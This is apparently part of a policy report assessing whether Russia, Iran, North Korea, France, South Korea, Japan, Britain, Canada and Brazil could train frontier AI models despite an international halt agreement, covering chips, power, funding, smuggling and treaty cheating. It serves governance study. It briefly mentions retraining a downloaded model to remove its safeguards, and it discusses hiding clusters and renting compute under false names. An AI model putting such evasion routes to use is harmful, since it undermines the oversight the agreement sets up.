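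Russian developers differ in how much they take from China. Sber trains its models from scratch, as *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes for the early ones, but it uses design features that DeepSeek published. Yandex started YandexGPT 5 Pro from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its smaller YandexGPT 5 Lite has 8 billion weights and, according to Yandex, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* finds that reliance on Chinese models is growing. Under membership A, Chinese developers would have to stop publishing frontier models and methods, so Russian teams would lose their main source of free research.

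Sber also released GigaChat 4's weights for anyone to use, modify and redistribute (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). If Sber did the same with a frontier model that the agreement prohibits, the parties to the agreement could not recall the copies.

### Chips made in Russia

Before the war, the Russian companies MCST and Baikal Electronics designed processors for TSMC to make at 28 and 16 nanometres. Russia's leading chip factory, Mikron, makes chips at 90 nanometres and older processes. When TSMC stopped supplying Russia, the designers could not simply move production to Mikron or to China. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explains that each factory has its own design rules, so adapting a chip for a new factory is only slightly easier than designing it again from scratch.

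Russian chipmakers now aim to produce 28-nanometre chips at home by 2030. These would be about as advanced as the chips from India's new factory and far too slow for frontier training. Russia's own lithography is much further behind, and its first domestic machine prints 350-nanometre features.

Baikal Electronics has planned a specialised AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Russian Baikal Electronics Set to Take on Nvidia with AI ASICs* quotes a former MCST employee's estimate that the project would take three years and cost about $21 million. The same money would buy about 850 H100s. Baikal would still need a foreign factory and foreign high-bandwidth memory to make the chip.

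In October 2026, a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI chips in critical infrastructure and state systems because Russia has none of its own, according to CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре* (2026).

### What China would have to supply

For a 10^26 FLOP training run, Russia would need about 6% of the better AI chips Huawei produces in 2026, which would cost around $2.5 billion. It would also need replacement parts and probably Huawei engineers for months.

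China has not yet agreed to anything on this scale. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, visited China in May 2026 to ask for its most advanced chips, but the talks were inconclusive, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters report. The state bank VTB began installing Chinese AI chips in March. It uses them for tasks such as speech recognition and running language models, but an engineer told T-invariant that creating new models on them is much harder.

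The simplest explanation for China's reluctance to supply Russia is that it is short of chips itself. Chinese companies may also fear American penalties, though Huawei has less to lose because it is already heavily sanctioned. China would also gain little from giving Russia a frontier model that China could not control. If it wanted to help, it could rent Russian developers chips located in China and cut off access if relations worsened.

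Beijing might still supply a cluster for political reasons. It could ask for cheap energy or military technology in return, and Russia would be easier to influence if it depended on Huawei for parts. Chinese companies could also build in Siberia for themselves, using their own chips and engineers while Russia supplied land and power. bne IntelliNews' *Russia turning Siberia into an AI computing hub* reports that China is already the biggest customer for computing there.

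### Renting abroad

A new Russian decree lets companies use foreign data centres if the security services approve. Kazakhstan is an obvious candidate, because it borders Russia and Yandex already has a large business there. The Kazakh group Freedom Holding plans a $2 billion AI hub and is ordering up to 300 Nvidia B300 servers for its first cluster, or up to 2,400 chips at eight per server. The full 2,400 chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about five days, but a 10^26 FLOP run would take almost 16 months.

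The full hub could hold enough chips for a faster training run, but American suppliers would have to deliver them. The November 2026 American rule on rented computing power also applies to Russian companies, because Russia is under an American arms embargo. Kazakhstan has joined both an American-led and a Chinese-led AI initiative, and RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports that Washington is signalling that Kazakhstan may have to choose a side.

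Russian companies used cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft until 2022, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank. When those providers withdrew, the companies had to replace them with domestic services.

### Power, money and people

Some parts of Russia have enough electricity for a frontier run. President Putin told an AI conference in November 2026 that shortages of power, grid capacity and components were holding the industry back. But a crackdown on illegal cryptocurrency mining freed an estimated 1.5 to 2 gigawatts in Siberia and the Far East, according to bne IntelliNews. That is more than 30 times what a 10^26 run on H100s needs and at least three times what a 10^27 run needs. Siberia's power is cheap because much of it comes from large dams, and the cold air reduces cooling costs.

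Existing sites also have enough nominal capacity for the smaller run. Cloud.ru, formerly part of Sber's group, leases 56 megawatts of data centre capacity and plans a new site near Moscow for 30 billion roubles, or about $400 million, according to www1.ru's *30 Billion for Clouds* (2026). Ordinary business computing presumably takes up much of the leased capacity.

The war makes large projects expensive. Sber expected a government deficit of 1.9% of GDP. The central bank had cut its key interest rate from 21% to 15% by spring 2026, but a $1 billion loan at that rate would still cost $150 million a year in interest. A private company would struggle to finance a cluster on these terms. Sber could afford one, since its 2024 profit of 1.58 trillion roubles (about $17 billion) was many times the price of the chips for a 10^26 run, but it cannot find a seller.

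Russia has lost many of the people who could use AI chips for frontier-scale training. About 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the IT workforce, left in 2022. One emigrant who worked in the sector told the Wall Street Journal that 70–80% of the most talented AI workers had gone. That figure is a guess, but developers of Sber's image model Kandinsky did leave soon after its launch. Some of the most successful Russian-founded technology companies now operate abroad, including the Dutch cloud company Nebius (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). GigaChat shows that a capable team remains, but that team probably has little experience working with tens of thousands of chips.

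### Sovereignty, treaties and inspectors

Putin has called for Russia to lead the world in AI and to develop its own "sovereign" systems. In November 2025 he said, "We cannot allow critical dependence on foreign systems," and described AI as a matter of "state, technological and value sovereignty". The policy has proved hard to carry out. One proposal would require that models be trained only by Russian companies and on Russian data. Even the state oil company Rosneft called this technically unworkable, according to Charter97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026).

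Putin's comments on international limits leave some room for agreement. In a February 2024 interview, he compared AI with nuclear weapons and said he expected states to negotiate rules once they felt the technology threatened humanity. But that December, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a United Nations resolution on military AI. Russia has also opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

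An agreement to stop frontier training could suit Russia better than most countries. Russia is far behind, so a halt would stop the United States from increasing its lead, and Russia would have to give up few projects of its own. Its government would probably want equal status with the United States and China, and an exemption for military systems. It might also demand relief from chip sanctions for permitted uses.

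The threat of losing American chips would put little pressure on Russia, which has already lost them, though it would worry the UAE or India. China would have far more influence. It supplies most of Russia's imported chips and buys much of its oil, so under membership A it could impose heavy economic losses on Russia for refusing. The draft treaty's last resort, disrupting a reluctant state's AI development, would be much more dangerous against a country with thousands of nuclear weapons.

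Russia might also sign an agreement and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them for about two decades. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty that let American inspectors check its nuclear forces. Russia has many closed military sites where it could easily hide the 320 H100s for a 10^24 FLOP training run. A cluster for a 10^26 FLOP run would be harder to hide, mainly because Russia would have to acquire the chips.

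### How large a run Russia could manage

Sber has already done runs above 10^24 FLOP, and it could do more under either membership with the chips it has.

A 10^26 FLOP run is unlikely under membership A. If Sber's 9,000 newer chips are all H100s and work as one cluster, the run would take almost 11 months at 40% of peak speed. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut that to perhaps six or seven months. If the chips are A100s, which lack 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, the run would take nearly three years. Experiments would multiply the time, and Sber would have to take the chips away from its customers. The government could shorten the run by seizing other companies' chips, but it would probably have to put most of the country's AI computing power in one place.

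Under membership B, a 10^26 run in Russia depends mainly on the Chinese government. If Huawei supplied 32,000 H100-equivalents and engineers to set them up, Russia could probably attempt one within a year or two. Gref's failure to secure a deal in May suggests that China would need a stronger reason than good relations with Russia, such as wanting a site for its own companies.

Russia could not carry out a 10^27 FLOP training run under either membership scenario in the next few years. China would have to give up almost two-thirds of Huawei's better 2026 chips to supply enough for one. If Chinese production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's most optimistic calculation, China could spare that many chips by 2030, and Siberia would have enough electricity to run them.

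## Iran and North Korea

Iran and North Korea have endured decades of sanctions rather than give up their nuclear programmes. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The threats that might bring the UAE or Malaysia into an AI agreement would probably matter less to these two governments. But both seem to have very few AI chips, and American companies cannot legally sell them any.

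### Iran's chips and plans

It is unclear how many AI chips Iran has. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, reached 0.56 petaflops when Amirkabir University of Technology unveiled it in 2021. About eight H100s could match that in 64-bit arithmetic. Traders have presumably brought in newer chips since then, as they have for Russia, but the country's published models give no sign of a large cluster. Dorna, a Persian-language model from the company Part AI, was adapted from Meta's Llama 3 and has only 8 billion weights.

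Iran's government mostly plans to use AI. In March 2025 it unveiled a prototype national AI platform, designed to keep working when the country is cut off from the foreign internet. In December 2026 President Masoud Pezeshkian called for practical uses that raise productivity, according to *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026) from the state broadcaster, Press TV. A few days earlier, Sharif University of Technology in Tehran had opened a centre that will use AI to reduce energy waste (Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026)). The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026) reports that the supreme leader wants more AI in security. Adapted versions of free models could serve most of these purposes.

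Iran's researchers are probably a greater strength than its hardware. Press TV's *Iran ranks among world’s top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026) reports a vice-president's claim that the country ranks 12th to 14th. This official boast presumably reflects research papers rather than large models. But many of the best graduates of Sharif and similar universities work in North America and Europe, and the war has given others a reason to follow them.

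### Electricity, suppliers and the war

Before the war, Iran generated roughly 15 times as much electricity as North Korea, but its summer peak demand still exceeded supply by more than 10 gigawatts. The government closed offices and cut power to factories. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s would need about 45 megawatts, or 0.1% of Iran's average pre-war output, and a 10^27 run would need about 1%. The government could power the smaller run by diverting electricity from other users. Cryptocurrency miners in Iran have used hundreds of megawatts, some of it with official permission.

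Those miners mostly use Chinese machines, which reached Iran in large numbers despite American sanctions. Chinese companies have also sold Iran restricted American technology. ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, pleaded guilty to this in 2017, and in 2018 a temporary American ban on selling it parts nearly put it out of business. Most Chinese companies with American suppliers would be wary of taking that risk. Huawei has less to lose, but it doesn't have enough chips for its Chinese customers.

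Iran could pay China for a cluster in oil, since China buys most of the oil Iran exports. Russia would be a poor alternative supplier because it can't get enough chips for itself.

A large cluster in Iran might not survive long enough to finish a training run. In June 2025, American aircraft dropped 14 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on two enrichment plants, one of them inside a mountain. The 2026 war has since shown that the United States and Israel are willing to attack again. Iran could hardly expect them to spare its data centres, because during the war it hit Amazon's in the Gulf and threatened those in the United States (Stephen N R, 2026, *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*).

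### What North Korea has

More is known about North Korea's hardware. A report by the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean research centre, found that most of it dates from 2016–2018 or consists of smuggled second-hand chips. The summary in the Human Rights Foundation's newsletter, *AI for Individual Rights*, adds that North Korean universities have probably achieved working face recognition, voice analysis and visual tracking with this hardware. The chips include old Nvidia graphics cards and Qualcomm processors, according to NK News' *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*.

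North Korea showed what appears to be its first chatbot in October 2026. Kim Il Sung University and a Pyongyang software company built it to answer questions on science and technology, and it displays a warning not to ask about politics. Analysts at 38 North, an American publication on North Korea, think the chatbot more likely runs on an open model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen than on a North Korean one. They also point to the country's lack of large data centres (Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026), a Reuters report).

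North Korea has published little AI research internationally. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) searched for papers from 2017 to 2023 using about 800 technical terms and found 161, which put the country 145th in the world. The count leaves out domestic journals, so it probably understates how much research the country does. It also includes papers that have little to do with language models, such as a 2017 study that used a small neural network to control electric motors for industrial robots.

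### Stolen money and scarce power

North Korea could pay for a 10^26 cluster with stolen funds. Hackers linked to the country stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, bringing their estimated total to $6.75 billion, according to the analysis firm Chainalysis (Payment Expert, *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025*, 2025). Most of the 2025 total came from one theft of $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit (Gerut, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, 2026). Two more thefts in April 2026 brought in almost $600 million.

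Electricity is harder to steal. The Korea Times' *N. Korea drums up renewable energy use amid sanctions-caused electricity shortage* (2026) gives South Korea's estimate that the North generated 25.3 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, an average of 2.9 gigawatts. That may be too high. For 2020, 38 North's *North Korea's Energy Sector* (2023) gives a similar South Korean figure of 23.9 billion, but also an estimate of only 14 billion from the Nautilus Institute, an American think tank. The electricity ranges below use the 2024 South Korean figure at one end and the Nautilus estimate at the other.

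| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for 90 days | 320 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Eight-chip servers to smuggle in | 40 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Power as a share of national generation | 0.02–0.03% | 1.6–2.8% | 16–28% |
| Price of the chips compared with 2025 thefts | Under 1% | 40–50% | 4–5 times |

The price is what a legal buyer would pay. Smugglers would charge more, and North Korea's government also needs the stolen money for weapons and imports. Still, a single theft as large as the Bybit theft would cover the chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run.

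The government could also supply 45 megawatts, because the grid gives priority to the armed forces and industry. But 38 North's *Beyond Pyongyang* (2026) reports accounts from escapees that even factories and official buildings often lack electricity. A new reactor at Yongbyon, the main nuclear site, appears to be starting up. It will probably produce 25 to 30 megawatts of electricity, too little for 32,000 H100s. A 10^27 run would use so much of the country's power that the government would have to shut down a large part of its industry.

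### Learning abroad

North Korea's specialists have long learned from foreigners, even though the United Nations has banned most scientific cooperation with the country since 2016. China took part in roughly 70 of the 161 papers, and one North Korean co-author of the motor study had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in Shenyang. Russia is now offering help too, and in October 2026 the Russian and North Korean education chiefs agreed to increase exchanges in AI (Sokolin, 2026, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*).

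North Koreans may gain more relevant experience from jobs at foreign companies. Thousands work remotely for these companies under false names, and some look for positions in AI development. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who used a language model to answer questions in an interview with an AI company. That same day, about 20 other companies showed interest in hiring this person for AI work. The government has authorised some of these workers to steal their employers' technology, and new research units near the main technical universities seem meant to collect what they learn.

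A few such workers could bring home useful methods, but they would be unlikely to learn how to run tens of thousands of chips, which only a small number of people at any company do. They might do more damage by stealing a finished model, and limits on training would not prevent this theft. The model's weights would fit on a single hard drive, so stealing them would cost North Korea far less than training a frontier model.

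### Centrifuges and chips

The best reason to take both countries seriously is their nuclear record. North Korea kept its weapons programme going through a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Iran faced sanctions, sabotage and the assassination of its scientists, yet by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. These two cases do not establish that a poor and isolated state can get any technology it wants badly enough.

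Iran and North Korea succeeded in enriching uranium by learning to make the equipment themselves. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter atoms, which can sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European company in the 1970s, and his network later supplied both countries. Centrifuges are difficult to build, but they require good metalwork rather than the world's most advanced factories. After the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, Iranian workshops replaced them within months.

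Neither country could replace 1,000 H100s with chips it made itself. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that North Korea has only three working semiconductor plants, and Iran has nothing close to a leading chip factory. Even China, which has far more money and engineers than either state, can't copy the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which contain over 100,000 parts.

Fissile material also lasts much longer than chips. Plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, so each kilogram North Korea makes adds to a lasting stock. If 9% of its chips failed each year, North Korea would have to smuggle in about 590 eight-chip servers a year to have 32,000 working H100s after ten years. It would still need about 200 servers a year if it extended the training run to nine months and used 11,000 chips. Russia, which is much richer, may have received only tens of servers through parallel imports in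 2026.

A large cluster would also be harder to hide than an enrichment plant. Iran built two enrichment plants in secret before outsiders exposed them, but a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year draws less than a megawatt. A 45-megawatt cluster gives off at least 45 times as much heat, which must be released where satellites can detect it.

Chips are in one respect easier to obtain than weapons-grade uranium, which nobody sells openly. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, and 32,000 H100s were only about 0.15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The draft treaty would make chips scarcer by tracking new ones from the factory onwards, as Scher and colleagues propose. A successful agreement would also stop the frontier from advancing, so a patient state could work towards a fixed level of capability.

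Other isolated states besides North Korea tried to build a bomb and failed. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network, but it never got a working enrichment plant and gave up in 2003. Iraq's programme ended after the 1991 Gulf War, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. A state that hopes to buy a cluster could have the same problem as Libya, which had the money and much of the equipment but too few people who could make it work.

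The nuclear comparison is therefore weak evidence that either country could do a 10^26 run on its own. It is much stronger evidence for a 10^24 run, which needs a small, easily hidden facility and equipment that a smuggling network could deliver in one shipment.

### A run of a few hundred chips

A 10^24 FLOP training run takes 320 H100s (40 servers) for 90 days, or about 80 H100s (ten servers) for a year. At the rate servers moved from India to Russia in 2024, 40 could arrive in less than a week. North Korea also borders China, and by Epoch AI's median estimate, one in 2,000 of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for the run.

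Older chips could also work. About 2,500 Nvidia V100s, released in 2017, would match 320 H100s. By the same rule of thumb, they would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which even North Korea could spare.

North Korea could also rent the chips abroad under a false name for $1–2 million. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* identifies cloud computing as a sanctions risk, and North Korean workers already have experience evading identity checks. Under the draft treaty, renting in a party state would be risky because any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval.

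The finished model would be weak by 2026 standards. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about four times as much computation to train. A team using the best current methods might match R1 with 10^24 FLOP, but a North Korean team would probably fall short. Much better models are also free to download. HRF describes GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-2026, as extremely close to the best American models at coding.

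Either government would gain more from downloading such a model than from training its own. Russia's GigaChat 4 has 708 billion weights, so at one byte per weight it would fit on two eight-chip H100 servers. Those 16 chips are the most the draft treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. The owner could then train the model further to write Korean propaganda or to remove its safeguards, using a small fraction of 10^24 FLOP.

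Hackers linked to North Korea already seem to benefit considerably from existing AI. They are widely suspected of the April 2026 thefts, and the forensics firm TRM Labs thinks the thieves used AI to choose targets and design the attacks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026). A weaker model built in North Korea would add little to what these hackers can already do.

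This could change during a long agreement. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2030 would match one of 8 × 10^25 FLOP using 2026 methods, which is close to today's frontier. Iran or North Korea would first have to learn the newer methods, so it matters a great deal whether the agreement also slows research and keeps the results secret.

### What either state could train

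| Size of run | Membership A | Membership B |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Probably feasible for both | Probably feasible for both |
| 10^26 FLOP | Very unlikely for either | Possible only if China supplies the chips |
| 10^27 FLOP | Out of reach | Out of reach before about 2030 |

The main doubt about the 10^24 run is whether either country has the engineers for it. Neither country has published a model that it trained from scratch at anything like that scale. Iran has the larger pool of researchers, and North Korea is probably better at smuggling and secrecy.

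Under membership A, China would enforce the agreement, and Iran and North Korea both depend on China for most of their trade. North Korea has defied China over nuclear tests, but it could do so because it no longer needed equipment from other countries.

Under membership B, China could supply either country with a 10^26 cluster for about $2.5 billion. Iran would be the more likely customer because it has oil and more electricity. But China has not yet agreed to supply Russia, which is a more important partner and much harder to bomb. As with Russia, China could keep control of the chips by letting visiting engineers use them in China.

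Shipping records showing thousands of AI servers entering either country would overturn the finding on 10^26, as would satellite images of a new site with cooling for tens of megawatts. A visible team of Huawei engineers setting up a training cluster in Iran would be an earlier warning. The finding on 10^24 would become firmer if either country released a large model of its own, particularly one not derived from Llama, Qwen or another free model.

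## Wealthy democracies and Brazil

France, South Korea, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom are rich, their companies have already trained large models, and they can buy advanced chips freely. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework would have put all five among 18 allies with almost no limit on chip imports. They are seldom called potential havens, mainly because most people expect American allies to join any agreement the United States signs. Finke's scenario, for example, starts with all of NATO inside the agreement.

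An ally could also join the agreement and leave later, which might be worse for the other parties than if it had refused to join. The draft treaty lets parties keep large clusters at monitored sites for permitted uses, such as running existing models. A party could therefore keep buying chips for years and then withdraw, with four months' notice if the agreement followed Finke's advice. A state that refused to join would be cut off from new chips before most of them arrived.

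### France and Mistral

France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors. In 2024 its net electricity exports were 89 terawatt-hours, an average of 10 gigawatts, or more than 20 times what a 10^27 run on H100s needs. The government uses this surplus to attract AI companies. World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity* reports that the state utility, EDF, has offered four of its sites for data centres.

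France also has Mistral, probably the strongest developer outside the United States and China. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200s. Running those chips for three months at 40% of peak speed would provide about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the draft treaty's limit and almost a tenth of the compute used in a frontier run.

The company has since bought far more chips. In June 2026 Nvidia wrote that Mistral's first deployment was running with 18,000 GB200s. The law firm Gide describes bank loans of about $830 million that help pay for 13,800 GB300s, a different chip, at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Adding the two figures could overstate the total, because together the batches would draw about 75 megawatts and the site has 40 to 44. One order may have partly replaced the other. Either batch could complete a 10^26 run, in two months on the GB200s or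 just under three on the GB300s.

Mistral owns and runs these chips, so no foreign operator could lock it out. It has promised some of their capacity to others, including Nvidia. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Microsoft will also use part of Mistral's European computing power, under a deal worth several billion dollars. A French government that wanted a forbidden training run would have to break or suspend such contracts, which is much easier than restarting a cluster that its operator has abandoned.

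| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Campus IA, Fouju | 1.4 GW | First three data centres due in early 2028 |
| Mistral's sites across Europe | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Almost none built by August 2026 |
| SoftBank, northern France | 3.1 GW by 2031 | Announced by June 2026 |
| Brookfield | €30 billion | No construction documented by June 2026 |

The lower three rows are mostly promises. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Mistral is financing its sites by selling five-year commitments that buyers cannot leave early. The SoftBank and Brookfield figures come from a list of pledges on Euronext. ActuIA's *SoftBank in France* (2026) notes that Brookfield made its original pledge in February 2025, and that nobody had publicly documented any construction 16 months later.

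The campus at Fouju, a village between Paris and Fontainebleau, is further along. The Emirati fund MGX is paying for the €50 billion project together with Mistral, Nvidia and France's state investment bank. According to Brie des Rivières et Châteaux's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), the project received its permits in July and August 2026, work was due to start in September, and Mistral has reserved up to 200 megawatts. At Stargate UAE's power per chip, that would power about 100,000 GB300s, which could finish a 10^27 run in just under four months. France could therefore have a domestic developer with enough hardware for such a run in 2028.

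Opposition could delay the data centre. Blot, in *Réduire l’empreinte environnementale et climatique d’un méga centre de données*, counted six legal challenges by October. The planning process has also made the site very hard to hide. Before work had begun, *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report published by Terra Daily, listed the site's 11 buildings, 613 backup generators and 680 cooling systems.

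Mistral's shareholders would complicate a cut-off. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung as the leader of its €3 billion funding round in September 2026. ASML led the previous round, and Nvidia is also an investor. These companies make the memory, lithography machines and chips that the parties would want to withhold. They would lose money by obeying a cut-off, but their governments could also use them to put pressure on Mistral.

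### South Korea and Japan

In 2025 the South Korean government chose three Korean cloud companies to buy and run about 10,000 Nvidia B200s and 3,000 H200s for national use. These chips are equivalent to roughly 26,000 H100s, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in under four months if they were all in one cluster, but the companies planned to keep them at separate sites. In October 2025 Nvidia also promised the country more than 260,000 chips over the following years. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver will get most of them, so Korean companies would own the hardware.

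Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy wrote in June 2026 that South Korea, Italy and Australia had no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. Given the purchases described above, this was probably out of date for South Korea by December, although it is unclear whether any single Korean site could yet do a 10^26 run. It may still be true of Australia. Whether it is true of Italy depends on what counts as major. The Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna has nearly 14,000 Nvidia A100s, equal to about 4,400 H100s, and could do a 10^24 run in a week.

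Korean developers have already passed the draft treaty's limit. SK Telecom's A.X K1 uses 33 billion active weights and trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Europe 2031 reports larger plans, including sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt, but the Korean grid is growing slowly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre takes 40 months there, and describe one transmission line that is eight years late.

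In Japan, the telecoms and investment group SoftBank said in July 2025 that it had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips totaling 13.7 exaflops, equivalent to about 14,000 H100s. These could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in seven months if SoftBank could join them into one cluster. It has probably bought more since. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, trained a 100-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 2024, using 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Japan's announced AI sites are mostly in the hundreds of megawatts, which would be enough for a 10^27 FLOP run if one of them had the right chips.

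Both countries import nearly all their fuel, so the parties could impose an oil and gas embargo, though they would be unlikely to start with one against a democracy. A fuel embargo would be less effective against France, which keeps years of uranium in stock.

### The United Kingdom and Canada

Britain has the expertise for frontier-scale training but much less of the hardware. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to Google and relies on Google's chips. An American law would therefore bind it even if Britain stayed outside the agreement. The largest British public machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and would need about 18 months to perform 10^26 FLOP.

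A private cluster could change this. Nscale, a British cloud company, announced in 2025 that it would install about 23,000 GB300s near London for Microsoft, with delivery in early 2027. These chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in seven weeks. But Microsoft would presumably control the software and withdraw immediately if there were a cut-off, so the government would need Nscale's help to restart the machines.

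This is the usual position outside France and South Korea. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* notes that American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that Britain and Japan, both once strong in supercomputing, played only marginal roles in AI as of March 2025.

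Canada gets about 60% of its electricity from dams and has announced AI sites of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts, according to Europe 2031. Its main AI developer is Cohere, in Toronto, whose Command A model has 111 billion weights. Cohere has not published the number of training tokens, but 1.5 trillion would be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, and most recent models of that size use several times as many. The federal government promised up to C$240 million to help Cohere get computing power from a new data centre in Ontario run by CoreWeave, an American company. It is unclear how many AI chips Canadian companies control themselves.

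### Brazil

Brazil, by contrast, has abundant power but few chips. Dams supply over half of its electricity, and grid operators often have to switch off wind and solar farms because the transmission lines can't carry all they produce. Europe 2031 lists planned sites of 1.5 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries other than China and India, a group that includes Brazil, had just 1% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025.

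One of Brazil's supercomputers could still be used to break the draft treaty. Pégaso, owned by the state-controlled oil company Petrobras, has about 2,000 A100s and could do 10^24 FLOP in a month and a half. Petrobras bought it to find oil. Brazilian developers have mostly adapted foreign models or trained small ones.

TikTok's planned data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará is the most interesting project for a haven. TikTok's parent, ByteDance, is one of China's leading AI developers. The site's first 200 megawatts are due in 2027 and would provide several times the power needed for a 10^26 run. American chips for it would now need a licence, both because Brazil is on the November 2026 list and because the customer is Chinese. If China were outside the agreement, ByteDance could try to bring in Huawei chips instead, but it would also want those chips for its data centres in China.

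### If a chip-making state refused

Membership A assumes that all the chip-making states have joined. If one stayed outside, the parties would lose control of both a step in the supply chain and a possible host.

| Hold-out | What would escape control | Could it supply itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most leading logic chips, packaging, many servers | Yes, for a short time |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, some leading logic | Partly, with Korean designs |
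| Japan | Chemicals and machines for chip factories | Not before its new factory works at scale |
| Netherlands | Advanced lithography machines | No |

Taiwan would be the hardest of these states to prevent from doing a large training run. Nvidia's output in 2026 averages about 63,000 H100-equivalents a day, and nearly all of it passes through Taiwanese factories. If Taiwan's government seized five days' worth of finished chips, it would have enough for a 10^27 FLOP run. But it could not keep production going for long, because TSMC relies on foreign memory, Japanese chemicals and Dutch machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, could disable its machines in Taiwan remotely.

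South Korea comes closest to making AI chips on its own. The Korean start-up Rebellions has designed a chip about as fast as an H100, and Samsung makes both its logic and its memory. The chip is meant for running models, so a developer would have to adapt it and its software for training. Korean factories also use American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Korean companies kept producing by using stockpiles and finding other suppliers, but an agreement would cut off most of those suppliers too.

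South Korea's memory chips would matter most under membership B, because a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output. If South Korea stayed outside the agreement and sold memory freely to China, Huawei could make far more AI chips, and other havens could buy some of them.

The Netherlands could do similar damage more slowly. It has no leading chip factory, so ASML's machines would help a haven only after years of work in someone else's factory, most likely a Chinese one. The parties could also stop ASML from building the machines, since their light sources come from California and their mirrors from Germany. Liu and Turobov argue more generally that neither a company's headquarters nor its place of production proves that a government controls the supply.

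Japan would be a problem mainly as a supplier. Its companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that leading chip factories use, and nearly all the machines that coat wafers with them. Rapidus, a state-backed company, plans to make leading logic chips in Hokkaido from 2027. Even if it succeeds, Japan would need ASML's machines and enough memory.

### Would any of them refuse?

Wealthy democracies refuse or leave treaties more often than their reputation suggests. South Korea has never joined the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, because it wants both weapons for use against North Korea. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2011. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the landmine ban because they feared Russia. Britain declined to sign even a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

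The United States was also outside the agreement in all of these cases. Wealthy democracies have less often rejected an agreement that the United States had joined, though Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and France stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. France also kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1974, despite the 1963 ban. This record suggests that most allies would join an agreement if the United States did, and that France is the most likely exception.

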